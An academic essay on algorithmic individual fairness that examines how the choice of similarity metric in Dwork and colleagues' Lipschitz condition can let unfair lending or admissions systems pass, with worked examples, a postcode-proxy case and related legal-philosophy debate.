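# Gerrymandering Individual Fairness Through the Choice of Similarity Metric

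## What individual fairness requires and who chooses the metric

Individual fairness requires that a system making decisions about people, such as a program that scores loan applicants, treat people similarly if they are similar for the task at hand. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, turned this idea into a mathematical test. A distance measure defines how similar any two people are, and the distance between them limits how differently the system may treat them. The result of the test therefore depends on the distance measure as much as on the decisions. Suppose a lender offers two equally creditworthy people very different terms. The lender fails the test if the measure places them close together, but passes if it places them far apart, for example because they live in different postcodes. Whoever chooses the measure can thus make a system pass without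 changing any of its decisions, even if the people who lose out mostly belong to one group.

### The Lipschitz condition

A decision system works from records. The feature space is the set of recorded properties by which it represents people, for example grades, income or browsing history. On that space someone defines a similarity metric, d, a function that takes two people and returns a number, small for similar people and large for dissimilar ones. The system itself is a mapping M, which assigns to each person x either a score or a set of probabilities over the possible outcomes, written Mx. The treatment distance, D, measures how far apart two such assignments are. The system satisfies individual fairness if, for every pair of people x and y,

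D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y).

Mathematicians call an inequality of this form a Lipschitz condition.

One common choice for D is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two people's chances of each outcome. *Fairness in Machine Learning*, a set of Harvard lecture notes (de Raaij, 2026), gives an example with two users and three possible outcomes. One user has probabilities 0.10, 0.21 and 0.69, and the other has 0.11, 0.20 and 0.69. Their total variation distance is half of 0.01 + 0.01 + 0, or 0.01, so the pair passes as long as d puts them at least 0.01 apart. When the only outcomes are acceptance and rejection, total variation distance is the difference between the two people's chances of acceptance.

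Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, gives an example in which the condition fails. Two college applicants from the same high school have similar grades and test scores. One comes from a less wealthy family, but Fleisher assumes that wealth has no bearing on who should get a place, so the metric excludes it. The distance between the applicants is 0.01. The system gives the first applicant 0.9 and the second 0.7, perhaps because it learned from historical admissions data. The treatment distance is 0.2, twenty times what the metric allows.

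The condition limits how differently people can be treated but never requires treating them differently. As Fleisher points out, a college that rejects every applicant satisfies it, although the capable applicants could reasonably call this unfair. Many systems will usually satisfy the condition for a given metric, and Dwork and colleagues choose among them according to the decision-maker's interests. The decision-maker specifies a loss function, which assigns a loss to each outcome for each person, and an optimisation procedure finds the mapping with the lowest expected loss that satisfies the condition for every pair of people.

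The guarantee applies to scores and does not automatically carry over to yes-or-no decisions made from them, as Räz (2023) notes in *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness*. Two people at distance 0.02 with scores of 0.69 and 0.71 satisfy the condition. If the cut-off for the loan is 0.70, one gets it and the other does not, so their treatment distance is 1.

*Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency* (Zhao and Ng, 2026) uses a common variant of the inequality, D ≤ c·d, which multiplies the distance by a constant. The constant can be absorbed into the metric, since multiplying every distance by c yields another metric, so whoever sets c is also setting the metric.

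The function d need not be a metric in the strict mathematical sense. A metric gives distance 0 only between a point and itself, but Dwork and colleagues allow two different people to be at distance 0, which is why Räz uses the term pseudo-metrics. If two applicants differ only in wealth, and d does not depend on wealth, their distance is 0 and the system must treat them exactly alike. In a footnote, Dwork and colleagues also drop the triangle inequality, the rule that the distance from x to z is never longer than the route through y. Fleisher observes that their proofs nevertheless rely on it.

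### Statistical parity and fairness gerrymandering

Group fairness measures compare groups, such as men and women, whereas individual fairness compares pairs of people. The most relevant group measure here is statistical parity. For scores, Räz defines it as equal averages for groups a and b, or E[R | a] = E[R | b], where R is the score and E the expected value. For yes-or-no decisions, it means equal rates of favourable decisions. An auditor can check statistical parity without making assumptions about the population. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) regard this as a main attraction of group measures.

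Dwork and colleagues found statistical parity insufficient and gave three cases in which it holds although the outcome is "blatantly unfair" to individuals. The first arises from ignorance. Suppose the most talented minority students go into engineering and the less talented into finance, while the reverse is true in the majority. An employer who looks for talent among finance students can hire at equal rates from both groups and still end up with the majority's strongest candidates and the minority's weakest. In the second case, an employer deliberately picks unqualified members of the minority to build a record that will justify rejecting the group later. In the third, an advertiser can show an offer to members of the minority who are likely to want it and to an equal share of the majority, chosen from people who are very unlikely to want it. The advertiser can then infer a good deal about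 people's group membership from their clicks.

Kearns and colleagues gave the problem of subgroups a name, fairness gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to fix a result. A classifier appears fair on each of a few predefined groups but badly violates the same standard on subgroups, such as particular combinations of race and gender. Their example, put into numbers for 400 applicants, looks like this:

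| Accepted | Men | Women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| White applicants | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Total | 100 of 200 (50%) | 100 of 200 (50%) | 200 of 400 (50%) |

A system can reject every black woman and every white man yet accept 50% of applicants of each race and each gender, so an auditor who compares only black with white applicants, or only men with women, finds no disparity. Such a pattern can be intentional or inadvertent, and Kearns and colleagues report that standard machine-learning methods produced similar subgroup violations on real data. Requiring parity for every conceivable subgroup would not work, because any system that makes mistakes is unfair to the "subgroup" of people it got wrong. Kearns and colleagues instead propose requiring parity across a large but structured family of subgroups,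 and prove that even checking this is computationally hard in the worst case.

Individual fairness compares people pair by pair. Suppose a black woman and a black man have the same qualifications and the metric puts them 0.05 apart. Her chance of acceptance is 0 and his is 1, so their chances differ by more than 0.05 and the pair violates the condition. Nobody had to list black women in advance as a group to check. But this finding depends entirely on the distance of 0.05. If the metric instead assigns distance 1 to any two people who differ in race or gender, every decision in the table passes. Dwork and colleagues also prove that individual fairness guarantees statistical parity between two groups only if the groups are close together under the metric.

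### Gerrymandering one measure with respect to another

Räz reads Dwork and colleagues' argument as a case of gerrymandering in one direction, in which statistical parity holds while individual fairness fails. He asks whether the reverse can also happen. Kearns and colleagues had used the term "gerrymandering" informally, so he first defines it for any two measures.

Let R be the scores that a system assigns, and let φ be a function that turns them into new scores, R′. Let F and F′ be two fairness measures, and a and b two groups. F can be gerrymandered to degree ε > 0 with respect to F′ if some φ satisfies both

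F(R′; a, b) = F(R; a, b)

and

|F′(R′; a) − F′(R; a)| − ε = |F′(R′; b) − F′(R; b)|.

The first equation means that F does not change, and the second that F′ changes by ε more for group a than for group b. Suppose F is individual fairness, which the old and the new scores both satisfy, and F′ is a group's average score. If φ lowers the average of group a from 0.60 to 0.52 and that of group b from 0.60 to 0.57, the changes are 0.08 and 0.03, so ε is 0.05. Statistical parity held for the old scores but does not hold for the new ones. Räz says that whether 0.05 is a lot depends on how undesirable such a gap is in the context. Because the changes are measured as absolute values, group a could either lose more or gain more than group b. In the cases Räz constructs, both groups lose and a loses more.

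Read strictly, the definition covers only changes to scores under a fixed metric. Räz discusses the choice of feature space and metric separately but also speaks of gerrymandering there, and this wider sense is the useful one. In this sense, someone gerrymanders a fairness measure by changing either the system or its test so that the measure still holds while another measure gets worse for one group. Transforming finished scores is an extra step that somebody may have to explain, whereas the framework requires someone to choose a metric, so a choice that harms a group can look like ordinary compliance.

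The definition of gerrymandering does not depend on motive. Räz calls gerrymandering malignant if someone chooses φ in order to change F′, and non-malignant if the change in F′ is unintended. He suggests that the second kind could result from routine processing, for instance when a developer sorts scores into risk bands of equal size. The distinction matters for assigning blame, but group a's average falls by the same amount in both cases.

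### Who was meant to set the metric

In the original proposal, the party that wants the decisions does not choose the metric. Dwork and colleagues call this party the vendor, and they designed their framework to work "without knowledge of or trust in this party". Their running example is an advertising network that sorted visitors to websites into 66 categories. The bank Capital One used these categories to decide which credit card to show each visitor. The bank may express any preference through the loss function, but the metric still limits how differently it can treat any two people.

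The metric that sets this cap is supposed to express the ground truth about who is similar for the task or, where that is unavailable, the best approximation on which society can agree. Dwork and colleagues assume that the metric is public and open to discussion and continual refinement. They expect that a regulator would typically impose it or a civil rights organisation would propose it. The test constrains a vendor much less if the vendor writes the metric, because it then sets the limit on its own conduct.

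*Fairness Through Awareness* describes justifying the availability of a suitable metric as among the most challenging aspects of its framework, although lenders already use credit scores as rough metrics, and colleges use combinations of grades and test results. Five years later, Dwork still had no solution. Interviewed for Quanta Magazine's *How to Force Our Machines to Play Fair* (2016), she doubted that humans could agree on which people deserve similar treatment, and added that the same two people need different metrics for different purposes. For example, it makes sense to discriminate between them when advertising hair products, but it is illegal to do so when advertising financial products. She proposed "sunshine", which meant publishing the metric, expecting the first version to be wrong, and giving people the right to argue about it.

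Fleisher sees the difficulty as one of principle. He describes two universities. The first uses a system that has learned from past decisions to prefer white applicants, and this preference even predicts success, because racism at the university and in the job market holds black students back. The second adds points to black applicants' scores on the SAT admissions test, to allow for possible bias in the test and unequal access to preparation, so that a black applicant with 1250 counts as close to a white applicant with 1400. Each system satisfies the Lipschitz condition under some metric. Only a moral judgement about which differences it is fair to count can distinguish the two, and someone has to make that judgement before there are any distances to compare. This seems right, and it makes the choice of metric more important, because whoever sets the metric settles a moral dispute, and a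 vendor, unlike a regulator, is a party to that dispute.

Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models* that the difficulty of obtaining a metric has prevented widespread adoption of individual fairness, since getting expert judgements for a whole population is hardly ever realistic. They propose estimating the metric from experts' answers to simpler questions of the form "is person i more similar to j or to k?". Zhao and Ng also stress that individual fairness can be put into practice only once someone has specified a notion of similarity. In their experiments, they specify one directly. They compute straight-line distances between people's standardised features, in the same representation that the predictive model uses, and select a threshold beyond which two people no longer count as comparable. This is sensible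 for an experiment, and they are explicit about it, but a company that did the same with a deployed system would be choosing the metric itself, a role that Dwork and colleagues had reserved for a regulator.

### The declared metric and the reference metric

A dispute over the result of a fairness test usually involves two metrics. The declared metric, d, is the one the official test uses. The reference metric, d*, is the one a critic considers right for the task.

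The distinction has precedents. Dwork and colleagues write d* for an unknown "right metric" and d for the one an analyst computes from a limited number of expert judgements, and Olson and colleagues also separate the true metric from the estimated one. In *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) identify a gap at an earlier stage, in the features. The attributes a decision should be based on form what they call the construct space, which nobody can observe. The recorded features form the observed space and may not reflect those attributes. They call the assumption that the two spaces are essentially the same "what you see is what you get".

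A violation is a pair of people whom the system treats more differently than a stated metric allows. The same pair can be a violation under one metric and not under another, so a system can pass its official test and still contain violations of the reference metric. This happens whenever, for some pair,

d*(x, y) < D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y).

Fleisher's two applicants have scores of 0.9 and 0.7. If the college declares a metric that counts family wealth and puts them 0.25 apart, the pair passes, because the treatment distance of 0.2 is now below the cap. But their scores haven't changed and they are still 0.01 apart under the reference metric, so the violation is as large as before.

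The room for this depends on how far the declared metric stretches the reference distances. Dwork and colleagues measure the mismatch by the distortion, C, the largest factor by which the two metrics differ on any pair, in either direction. A system that passes under d satisfies D ≤ d ≤ C·d*, so no two people receive more than C times the difference in treatment that the reference metric allows. With a distortion of 1.5, the gap between the two applicants could be at most 0.015. In the example the distortion is at least 25, which permits a gap of 0.25. If the reference metric puts two people at distance 0 and the declared metric does not, no finite C exists, and some declared metrics permit any decision rule. C is also a single worst-case figure for the whole population, so it does not show whether the stretched pairs are scattered at random or mostly pair members of one group with everyone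 else. Only the second pattern is gerrymandering against a group.

The reference metric has no special authority, because it is a critic's claim and, by Fleisher's argument, rests on a moral judgement just as the declared metric does. The college might defend counting wealth, for instance because it predicts who will complete the degree, and the critic would then have to argue that counting it is unfair. The inequality narrows the dispute to which of two distances is right for particular pairs of people.

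## Metrics that allow any decision rule to pass

Anyone who wants a particular system to satisfy the Lipschitz condition can read a suitable metric off the system's own outputs. For a system M, take the distance between two people to be the difference in how M treats them:

d_M(x, y) = D(Mx, My).

The condition then becomes D(Mx, My) ≤ D(Mx, My), which is true for every pair. *Fairness in Machine Learning: Part 1* (2018), a set of slides from a Duke University course, lists among the framework's caveats that every classifier is fair under some distance.

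### A metric fitted to a system

Suppose a lender gives Ana a 0.9 chance of a loan, Ben 0.7 and Carla 0.2. If D is the total variation distance, the fitted metric puts Ana and Ben 0.2 apart, Ben and Carla 0.5 apart, and Ana and Carla 0.7 apart. These look like ordinary distances, because each is the same in both directions and the route from Ana to Carla through Ben is no shorter than the direct one. The fitted metric always has these properties because D has them.

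The fitted metric d_M is also the smallest metric under which M passes, because M passes under a metric d exactly when d(x, y) ≥ D(Mx, My) = d_M(x, y) for every pair. Anyone with access to the scores could recognise the fitted metric, so to disguise it the lender can look for a formula in income, job history and address whose distances never fall below the fitted ones, and publish that instead.

Some systems still fail under a fitted metric. If the lender later lowers Ben's chance to 0.6 and leaves Ana's at 0.9, the gap of 0.3 exceeds their distance of 0.2, so the new system fails under the old metric. But if the lender is allowed to refit the metric after every change, no change can make the system fail. A pass is informative only if somebody chose the metric for reasons other than the system's outputs.

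### The trivial and the discrete metric

Räz considers metrics that a person could write down without seeing any system. The trivial metric sets every distance to 0, so the system must give everyone the same score. The lender could offer Ana, Ben and Carla a 0.5 chance each, or reject all three.

The discrete metric is at the other extreme. It assigns a distance of 0 to identical records and 1 to any two records that differ. Räz combines it with a feature space that has unique identifiers, so no two people have the same record. His examples are complete DNA sequences, pictures of faces and fingerprints, but an application number would also work. His Proposition 29 states that every system satisfies individual fairness if there are unique identifiers, the metric is discrete and the treatment distance never exceeds 1.

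Any two different people have different records, because the feature space has unique identifiers, so the discrete metric puts them at distance 1. Their treatment distance is at most 1 by assumption. Hence D ≤ d for every such pair, whatever the system does.

Even without identifiers, any rule that computes a score from the record passes under the discrete metric, since people with the same record automatically get the same score. With identifiers in the record, the decision-maker can express any assignment of scores to people as such a rule, including a list of names with a score beside each.

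The assumption that D never exceeds 1 also matters. Total variation distance meets it, but Dwork and colleagues offer a second treatment distance that does not. This distance is the logarithm of the largest ratio between two people's probabilities of the same outcome. At a distance of 1, neither person's probability of an outcome can be more than e (about 2.72) times the other's. If Ana's chance of a loan is 0.9, her chance of rejection is 0.1, so Ben's chance of rejection can be at most 0.27 and his chance of a loan must be at least 0.73. Under this distance, the discrete metric rules out definite yes-or-no decisions that differ between people, because the ratio of a probability of 1 to a probability of 0 is infinite. Any other metric with finite distances, fitted or not, would rule them out too.

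The feature space can also be so coarse that it has the effect of the trivial metric. If it consists of a single point, everyone has the same record and the system cannot tell people apart. Most real feature spaces lie somewhere between this and one that gives each person a unique record. In the advertising example of Dwork and colleagues, one of the 66 categories is "White Picket Fences", made up of people aged 25 to 44 with children, some college education and a median household income of just over $50,000. A bank that knew only the category would have to treat everyone in it alike, but under the discrete metric it could treat them as differently as it liked from people in any other category.

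### Why the scale of the distances matters

The discrete metric allows any decision rule only because its one non-zero distance equals the largest possible treatment distance. If the non-zero distance were 0.2 instead, no two people's scores could differ by more than 0.2. The lender could still choose any scores within that limit. It could give every member of one group 0.4 and everyone else 0.6, which is the largest gap between group averages that the metric allows.

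If the lender then approves everyone with a score of at least 0.5, one group gets all the loans. The guarantee doesn't prevent this because it covers only the scores. The Duke slides show that if the test applies to the decisions themselves and every distance is below 1, the only yes-or-no rule that passes without randomness gives everyone the same answer. A lender that wanted to treat people differently would have to use a lottery, with chances of approval no more than 0.2 apart. Dwork and colleagues prove that any further processing of the lottery's outcomes preserves the guarantee. Their proof doesn't cover comparing the chances themselves with a cut-off, because that bypasses the lottery.

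Dwork and colleagues say that a weakness of total variation distance is that the metric must be scaled so that distances are very close to 0 between similar people and close to 1 between very dissimilar people. The condition does not check whether a metric is scaled this way.

Räz concludes that his result does not depend on peculiarities of the discrete metric. It depends on how much weight a metric puts on features that tell individuals apart. Suppose a lender measures distance by repayment history and adds 0.3 whenever two people have different application numbers. Ana and Ben can then have identical repayment histories but chances of 0.9 and 0.6 of getting a loan. Adding 0.01 instead would limit the gap between their chances to 0.01, while adding 1 would allow any gap between any two applicants, whatever their repayment histories.

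### Absolute individual fairness

One way to avoid arguing about features is to base similarity on what actually happens to people. Let Y be the true outcome, such as whether a person repays a loan, and P(Y | x) the distribution of that outcome for people with record x. Under what Räz calls absolute individual fairness, two people with the same P(Y | x) must get the same distribution of predictions. Räz shows that this is a form of individual fairness in which the distance between two people is 0 if they have the same P(Y | x) and 1 otherwise, and the treatment distance is also either 0 or 1.

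In the following example, Ana and Ben are equally likely to repay and Carla is less likely.

| | True chance of repaying | System 1 | System 2 | System 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Ben | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Carla | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Absolute individual fairness | | passes | fails | passes |

System 2, the lender's original, fails because Ana and Ben get different scores. System 3 passes even though it gives the least reliable borrower by far the highest score, because the requirement only covers people whose chances are exactly equal.

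Proposition 34 expresses this in terms of sufficient statistics. A statistic, meaning any summary of a person's record, is sufficient for Y if the rest of the record adds nothing to the prediction of Y once the statistic is known. A minimal sufficient statistic can be computed from every other sufficient statistic, so it keeps as little information as possible. Let T be the minimal sufficient statistic for the true outcome and U the one for the system's predictions. Under the proposition, a system satisfies absolute individual fairness exactly when U is a function of T. This means that T divides people into classes whose members have equal prospects, and the system may merge these classes but not split them.

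To prove the first direction, Räz assumes that the system satisfies the requirement and takes two people with the same value of T. They have the same distribution of true outcomes, so they get the same distribution of predictions and therefore have the same value of U. This holds for any two such people, so U is a function of T. Conversely, if U is a function of T, two people with the same distribution of true outcomes have the same value of T, so they have the same value of U and get the same distribution of predictions.

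How much the requirement restricts a system therefore depends on the size of the classes. If each class contains only one person, every system passes. Räz uses the Pitman–Koopman–Darmois theorem to argue that we should usually expect small classes. He takes the theorem to imply that T will not be much coarser than the record itself unless X follows a distribution from the exponential family. If the records include unique identifiers, almost everyone would then be in a class of their own.

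The theorem does not support this conclusion because it concerns repeated independent observations from a family of distributions with an unknown parameter, such as many tosses of a coin whose bias is unknown. It states that, under certain regularity conditions, only exponential families have a sufficient statistic whose number of components stays fixed as the sample grows. In the coin example, the number of heads is such a statistic, since it remains a single number however many tosses there are. Absolute individual fairness involves one record per person and one outcome to predict, with no growing sample and no parameter to estimate.

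Under Räz's definitions, T for a yes-or-no outcome is P(Y = 1 | x), the probability that a person with record x has the outcome. It is sufficient because anyone who knows it can predict Y as well as someone who knows the whole record. It is minimal because every sufficient statistic must determine it. T is therefore a single number, however many features the record has.

Part of Räz's conclusion still holds, because even a single number can differ for every person. If few people have exactly the same chance of repaying, the requirement covers few pairs. A system could score Ana 0.95 and Ben 0.05 even though their chances are 0.8000 and 0.8001. But whether few people share a chance depends on the population, and unique identifiers don't guarantee it. An application number unrelated to repayment doesn't change anyone's chance of repaying. If repayment depends on only three yes-or-no features,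 there are at most eight different chances, so 800 applicants fall into classes that average at least 100 people, even if their records include their DNA.

Identifiers can even make the requirement stricter if P(Y | x) means the observed frequency among people with record x. If each record belongs to one person, who either repays or does not, that frequency is always 0 or 1. There are then only two classes, and the system must give the same score to everyone who will repay, which is very demanding. Räz's conclusion requires reading P(Y | x) as each person's own chance of repaying, strictly between 0 and 1.

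On that reading, nobody can observe the chances, so someone has to estimate them with a model, and choosing the model means choosing the metric. Eva (2024), in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, raises two objections to deriving similarity from a predictive model. The first is that it leads to a regress, because the model that supplies the metric is also a predictive algorithm whose fairness can be questioned. Testing it with the Lipschitz condition would require another metric, and exempting it would mean judging one algorithm's fairness with another whose fairness nobody has checked. The second objection is that many models can be equally accurate while relying on different features. One might estimate 0.80 for both Ana and Ben, while another estimates 0.82 and 0.78. Only the first model requires that they get the same score. Eva sees no principled way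 to choose between such models.

### The charge that "treat like cases alike" is empty

Legal philosophers debated this problem long before anyone applied it to algorithms. Individual fairness is a version of Aristotle's principle that like cases should be treated alike. *Constitutional Law and Equality*, a chapter in a companion to legal philosophy, describes this principle as part of his concern with proportional equality. In *The Empty Idea of Equality* (1982), the law professor Peter Westen argued that the principle has lasted for thousands of years because it has no content.

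Burton (1982), in *Comment on "Empty Ideas"*, sets out and then attacks Westen's argument that the principle of treating like people alike is circular. If "alike" means alike in every respect, the principle applies to nobody, because no two people are. If it means alike in some respect, the principle requires equal treatment of everyone, because any two people share something. Westen therefore takes it to mean alike in a morally relevant respect, but identifying those people already requires a rule about who should get what. He argues that this rule settles every case by itself, so the principle adds only that people whom the rule treats alike should be treated alike.

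The two absurd readings correspond closely to Räz's extreme cases. Under the discrete metric with unique identifiers, people are alike only if they are alike in every respect, so the metric constrains no one. Under the trivial metric, everyone is alike, so everyone must receive the same treatment. Räz links his Proposition 29 to this older problem.

Westen's further claim, that equality becomes superfluous once the standard is in place, fits individual fairness less well. His rules prescribe how to treat each person, whereas a metric gives only the distances between people. Dwork and colleagues point out that one advertiser could use a metric of creditworthiness to reach people with good credit, and another could use the same metric to reach people with poor credit. The Lipschitz condition turns the distances into a limit on how differently people can be treated. Requiring similar treatment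 for similar people therefore adds something to the metric, although this requirement still depends on an outside definition of similarity.

Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, observes that a man and a woman with the same qualifications count as similar only if gender is left out, and that consistency alone cannot justify leaving it out. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) notes that defining an agreed metric would seem to require solving a hard fairness problem first. *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) calls similarity between people an "essentially contested construct", meaning that there are competing accounts of what it is and the right one depends on the context. On this view, more precise measurement would not end the disagreement, because people disagree about what they are trying to measure.

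Burton replied to Westen that rules are empty in the same sense. The US constitution forbids Congress to abridge freedom of speech, but the text alone does not determine whether hanging a governor in effigy is speech. A court has to decide whether the act is more like a public speech criticising the governor or more like hanging an actual person. It does so by analogy, which means judging which cases are alike. If emptiness were a reason to abandon equality, it would also be a reason to abandon rules, and legal argument would become impossible. Westen still maintained, in a reply to other critics titled *The Meaning of Equality in Law, Science, Math, and Morals* (1983), that equality is empty by its very meaning and that confusion arises when people neglect this.

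Burton seems to undermine Westen's conclusion that the principle of equality is useless, even though he accepts Westen's premise that the principle needs outside content.

### Individualised justice

A metric that separates everyone might seem to have the one attraction of treating each person as an individual. Binns discusses this idea as individual justice, which holds that people deserve to be assessed on their own qualities and circumstances, without generalisations from similar cases. He traces it to another of Aristotle's maxims, that it is impossible to speak correctly about some things in general terms. German lawyers call it *Einzelfallgerechtigkeit*, or justice in the particular case.

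Binns argues that individual fairness cannot provide this. Once a developer has selected the features and trained the model, everyone with the same features gets the same result, based on the outcomes of earlier people with those features. He concludes that individual fairness is a fine-grained kind of group generalisation, in which each group consists of people with identical features.

Räz objects that this depends on the feature space. If the features are rich enough to distinguish any two people, each point in the space represents only one person. Under the discrete metric, the system then need not generalise at all, and individual fairness becomes a kind of individualised justice.

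Räz is right that the condition is compatible with individualised decisions, but it permits different treatment without requiring that anyone be assessed individually. Suppose a loan officer overrides the score of an applicant who missed payments while in hospital, and also that of an applicant whose accent she dislikes. Both overrides pass under the discrete metric with unique identifiers, but only the first is what advocates of individual justice have in mind. Binns's argument also concerns how a trained model arrives at its scores. A model has to learn from other people's outcomes, so adding a feature that no two people share, such as an application number, gives it nothing to generalise from and does not make its scores reflect anyone's particular circumstances.

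The officer's second victim would also find it hard to complain. No pair of people can violate a metric that every system passes, so the test produces no evidence of harm to individuals. In *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?*, Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues (2025) adapt measures of individual unfairness to show how harm is distributed between groups, but they keep the evidence of harm to individuals so that people can seek recourse.

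### The defence that the form is meant to be filled

Defenders of individual fairness can accept nearly all of this. Dwork and colleagues never presented the inequality as a complete account of fairness. A justified metric is supposed to supply its content. They describe their machinery as "agnostic" about whether the metric is correct, and they allow it to be deliberately adjusted. Fleisher argues that the principle is empty, but does not conclude that it is false or that people should stop using it. Fleisher thinks it may still be a useful way to combine fairness judgements made on other grounds.

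Binns gives an example of such content. Two applicants have the same exam result, but one took the exam in her second language. A college might reasonably infer that she is more capable and adjust the distances accordingly. Fleisher's second university made a similar adjustment when it added points to black applicants' SAT scores. Each adjustment depends on a factual claim and a moral view about which disadvantages should count, and a critic can dispute either.

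Other fairness measures also depend on outside judgments. Eva concludes that similarity has a principled measure only for groups, and prefers a criterion under which the gap between two groups' average scores can be no larger than the gap between their actual rates of the outcome. But this criterion also depends on a choice of what counts as similar. If past discrimination has raised one group's rate of default, the criterion permits higher risk scores for that group, and Eva sets aside the question of whether this is unfair.

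Räz accepts that making such choices explicit has some merit, but he asks why people should have to express them as distances. A metric cannot, for instance, require that a more suitable applicant score higher than a less suitable one. The defence does not meet this objection, but it does meet the charge that any system can pass, provided that whoever is responsible for the metric must justify it without referring to the system's outputs. A fitted metric has no such justification. To justify the discrete metric, the lender would have to argue that any two applicants, however alike their finances, are as different as two applicants can be. Most people would not accept that argument, but they might well accept a metric built from income, job history and address.

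## How feature weights place unequal treatment on one group

A metric can work against a group and still be easier to defend than the discrete metric. It can use only ordinary features, as long as one of them is a proxy, meaning a recorded feature, such as postcode, that correlates with group membership. Giving weight to a proxy increases the distance between most members of one group and most members of the other. The Lipschitz condition then permits large differences in treatment between the groups, but still limits how differently the lender can treat two people from the same postcode.

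### A worked example with two postcodes

The following example is an illustration, with figures chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. A lender has 2,000 applicants, 1,000 in group a and 1,000 in group b. Each has a merit s, which summarises everything in their finances that bears on the loan. In both groups, merit is uniform between 0.3 and 1, so every value in that range is equally common. Applicants live in postcode 0 or postcode 1, and merit is independent of postcode. The groups differ only in where they live: 90% of group a live in postcode 1, compared with 10% of group b. The lender takes 0.3 off the score of everyone in postcode 1:

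score = s − 0.3p.

It declares the metric

d = |s − s′| + 0.3|p − p′|.

Every pair of applicants satisfies the fairness condition. If two applicants share a postcode, their scores differ by |s − s′|, which equals their distance. If they live in different postcodes, the deduction can add at most 0.3 to the difference between their scores, and their distance already includes that 0.3.

This metric is a fitted metric written as a simple formula. *Individual Fairness Revisited* (Yeom and Fredrikson, 2020) proves that, for a score that is a weighted sum of features, the smallest weighted metric under which it passes adds up the differences in the features, each multiplied by the size of its weight in the score. The paper proposes deriving metrics from models to help people discuss fairness, because judging whether a given metric is reasonable may be easier than constructing one. Here a reader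 of the formula could see that living in the other postcode counts as much as a difference of 0.3 in merit, or 43% of the whole range.

Checking only whether the metric uses group membership would not reveal the unequal treatment. Yeom and Fredrikson point out that a hiring model does not use race directly if it satisfies individual fairness under a metric that puts two people who differ only in race at distance 0. The lender's metric passes the equivalent check, because it puts two applicants with the same merit and postcode at distance 0 whatever their groups.

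Suppose a critic argues that only merit should count and proposes the reference metric d* = |s − s′|. Pairs from the same postcode still pass. For a pair from different postcodes, let m be the postcode 1 applicant's merit minus the other's. Their scores differ by |m − 0.3| and their reference distance is |m|, so the pair passes only if m is at least 0.15. If both applicants have merit 0.7, their scores are 0.4 and 0.7. Their reference distance is 0, so this is a violation. If the postcode 1 applicant has merit 0.9 instead, the scores are 0.6 and 0.7. The gap of 0.1 is within the reference distance of 0.2, so the pair passes even though the applicant with more merit gets the lower score.

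Of the million pairs from different postcodes, about 69% violate the reference metric. In 81% of these violations, the person marked down belongs to group a and the other person to group b. In 1% it is the other way round, and the remaining 18% involve two members of the same group.

| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants in postcode 1 | 900 of 1,000 | 100 of 1,000 |
| Mean merit | 0.65 | 0.65 |
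| Mean score | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Accepted with a cut-off of 0.5 | about 33% | about 67% |

The mean scores differ because the deduction lowers group a's average by 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 and group b's by 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03. With a cut-off of 0.5, an applicant in postcode 0 needs a merit of at least 0.5, which 71% of residents have. An applicant in postcode 1 needs at least 0.8, which only 29% have. The groups' acceptance rates differ by 34 percentage points, more than the 0.24 gap in mean scores, because the guarantee does not cover decisions made with a cut-off. If the lender used each score as the applicant's chance in a lottery, it would accept 38% of group a and 62% of group b. If it instead gave the same number of loans to the applicants with the most merit, it would accept half of each group.

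The deduction applies to 1,000 people, 900 of whom are in group a. The lender can truthfully reply that it treats neighbours alike, whatever their group, and an auditor who compared only neighbours would confirm this.

The harm to group a depends on the correlation between postcode and group. If half of each group lived in each postcode, the scores would violate the reference metric just as often, but both groups would have a mean score of 0.50. In general, the deduction creates a gap between the groups' mean scores equal to the weight on postcode times the difference between the groups' shares in postcode 1. Here the gap is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24.

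The distances show the same pattern. On average, the postcode term adds 0.246 to the distance between a member of group a and a member of group b, but only 0.054 to the distance between two members of the same group.

### The earthmover distance and the largest possible gap

Dwork and colleagues prove how large a gap the Lipschitz condition allows between two groups. Their result uses the earthmover distance, which is the least average distance, under a given metric d, that one group's members must be moved to match the other group's distribution. A plan for moving them specifies the share h(x, y) of group a that moves from x to y, for every pair of points x and y in the feature space. The shares leaving each point must add up to group a's share there, and the shares arriving must add up to group b's. A plan's average distance is the sum of h(x, y)·d(x, y) over all pairs, and the earthmover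 distance is the lowest average of any plan.

Suppose the treatment distance is total variation distance and d is a metric that satisfies the triangle inequality but can assign distance 0 to different people. Then, by the theorem, no system that satisfies the Lipschitz condition can produce a gap between the groups larger than their earthmover distance. If d also never exceeds 1, some system that satisfies the condition produces a gap of exactly that size.

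The upper limit has a short proof. Let f be any score that passes, read as a chance of acceptance, and take any plan h. Because the plan turns group a's distribution into group b's, the difference between their average scores is the average change in score along the moves:

mean of b − mean of a = Σ h(x, y)·[f(y) − f(x)] ≤ Σ h(x, y)·d(x, y).

The inequality holds because f passes, so moving from x to y changes the score by at most d(x, y). The inequality is true of every plan, including the one that minimizes the distance moved. Swapping the groups gives the same limit in the other direction.

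To show that some score reaches the limit, Dwork and colleagues look for the score with the largest gap among those that pass. A score used as a probability must have values between 0 and 1, but the upper bound doesn't affect the largest gap. Subtracting the same number from all of a score's values leaves its gap unchanged, so one can set the lowest value to 0. No value then exceeds 1, because no distance exceeds 1.

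Finding the best score is now a linear program, meaning that it maximises a weighted sum subject to linear inequalities. Every linear program has a companion problem, called its dual, and by a standard theorem both have the same optimal value. The dual here is to move group a onto group b with the least total distance travelled, with stops allowed on the way. By the triangle inequality, a detour is never shorter than the direct route, so the least total distance is the earthmover distance.

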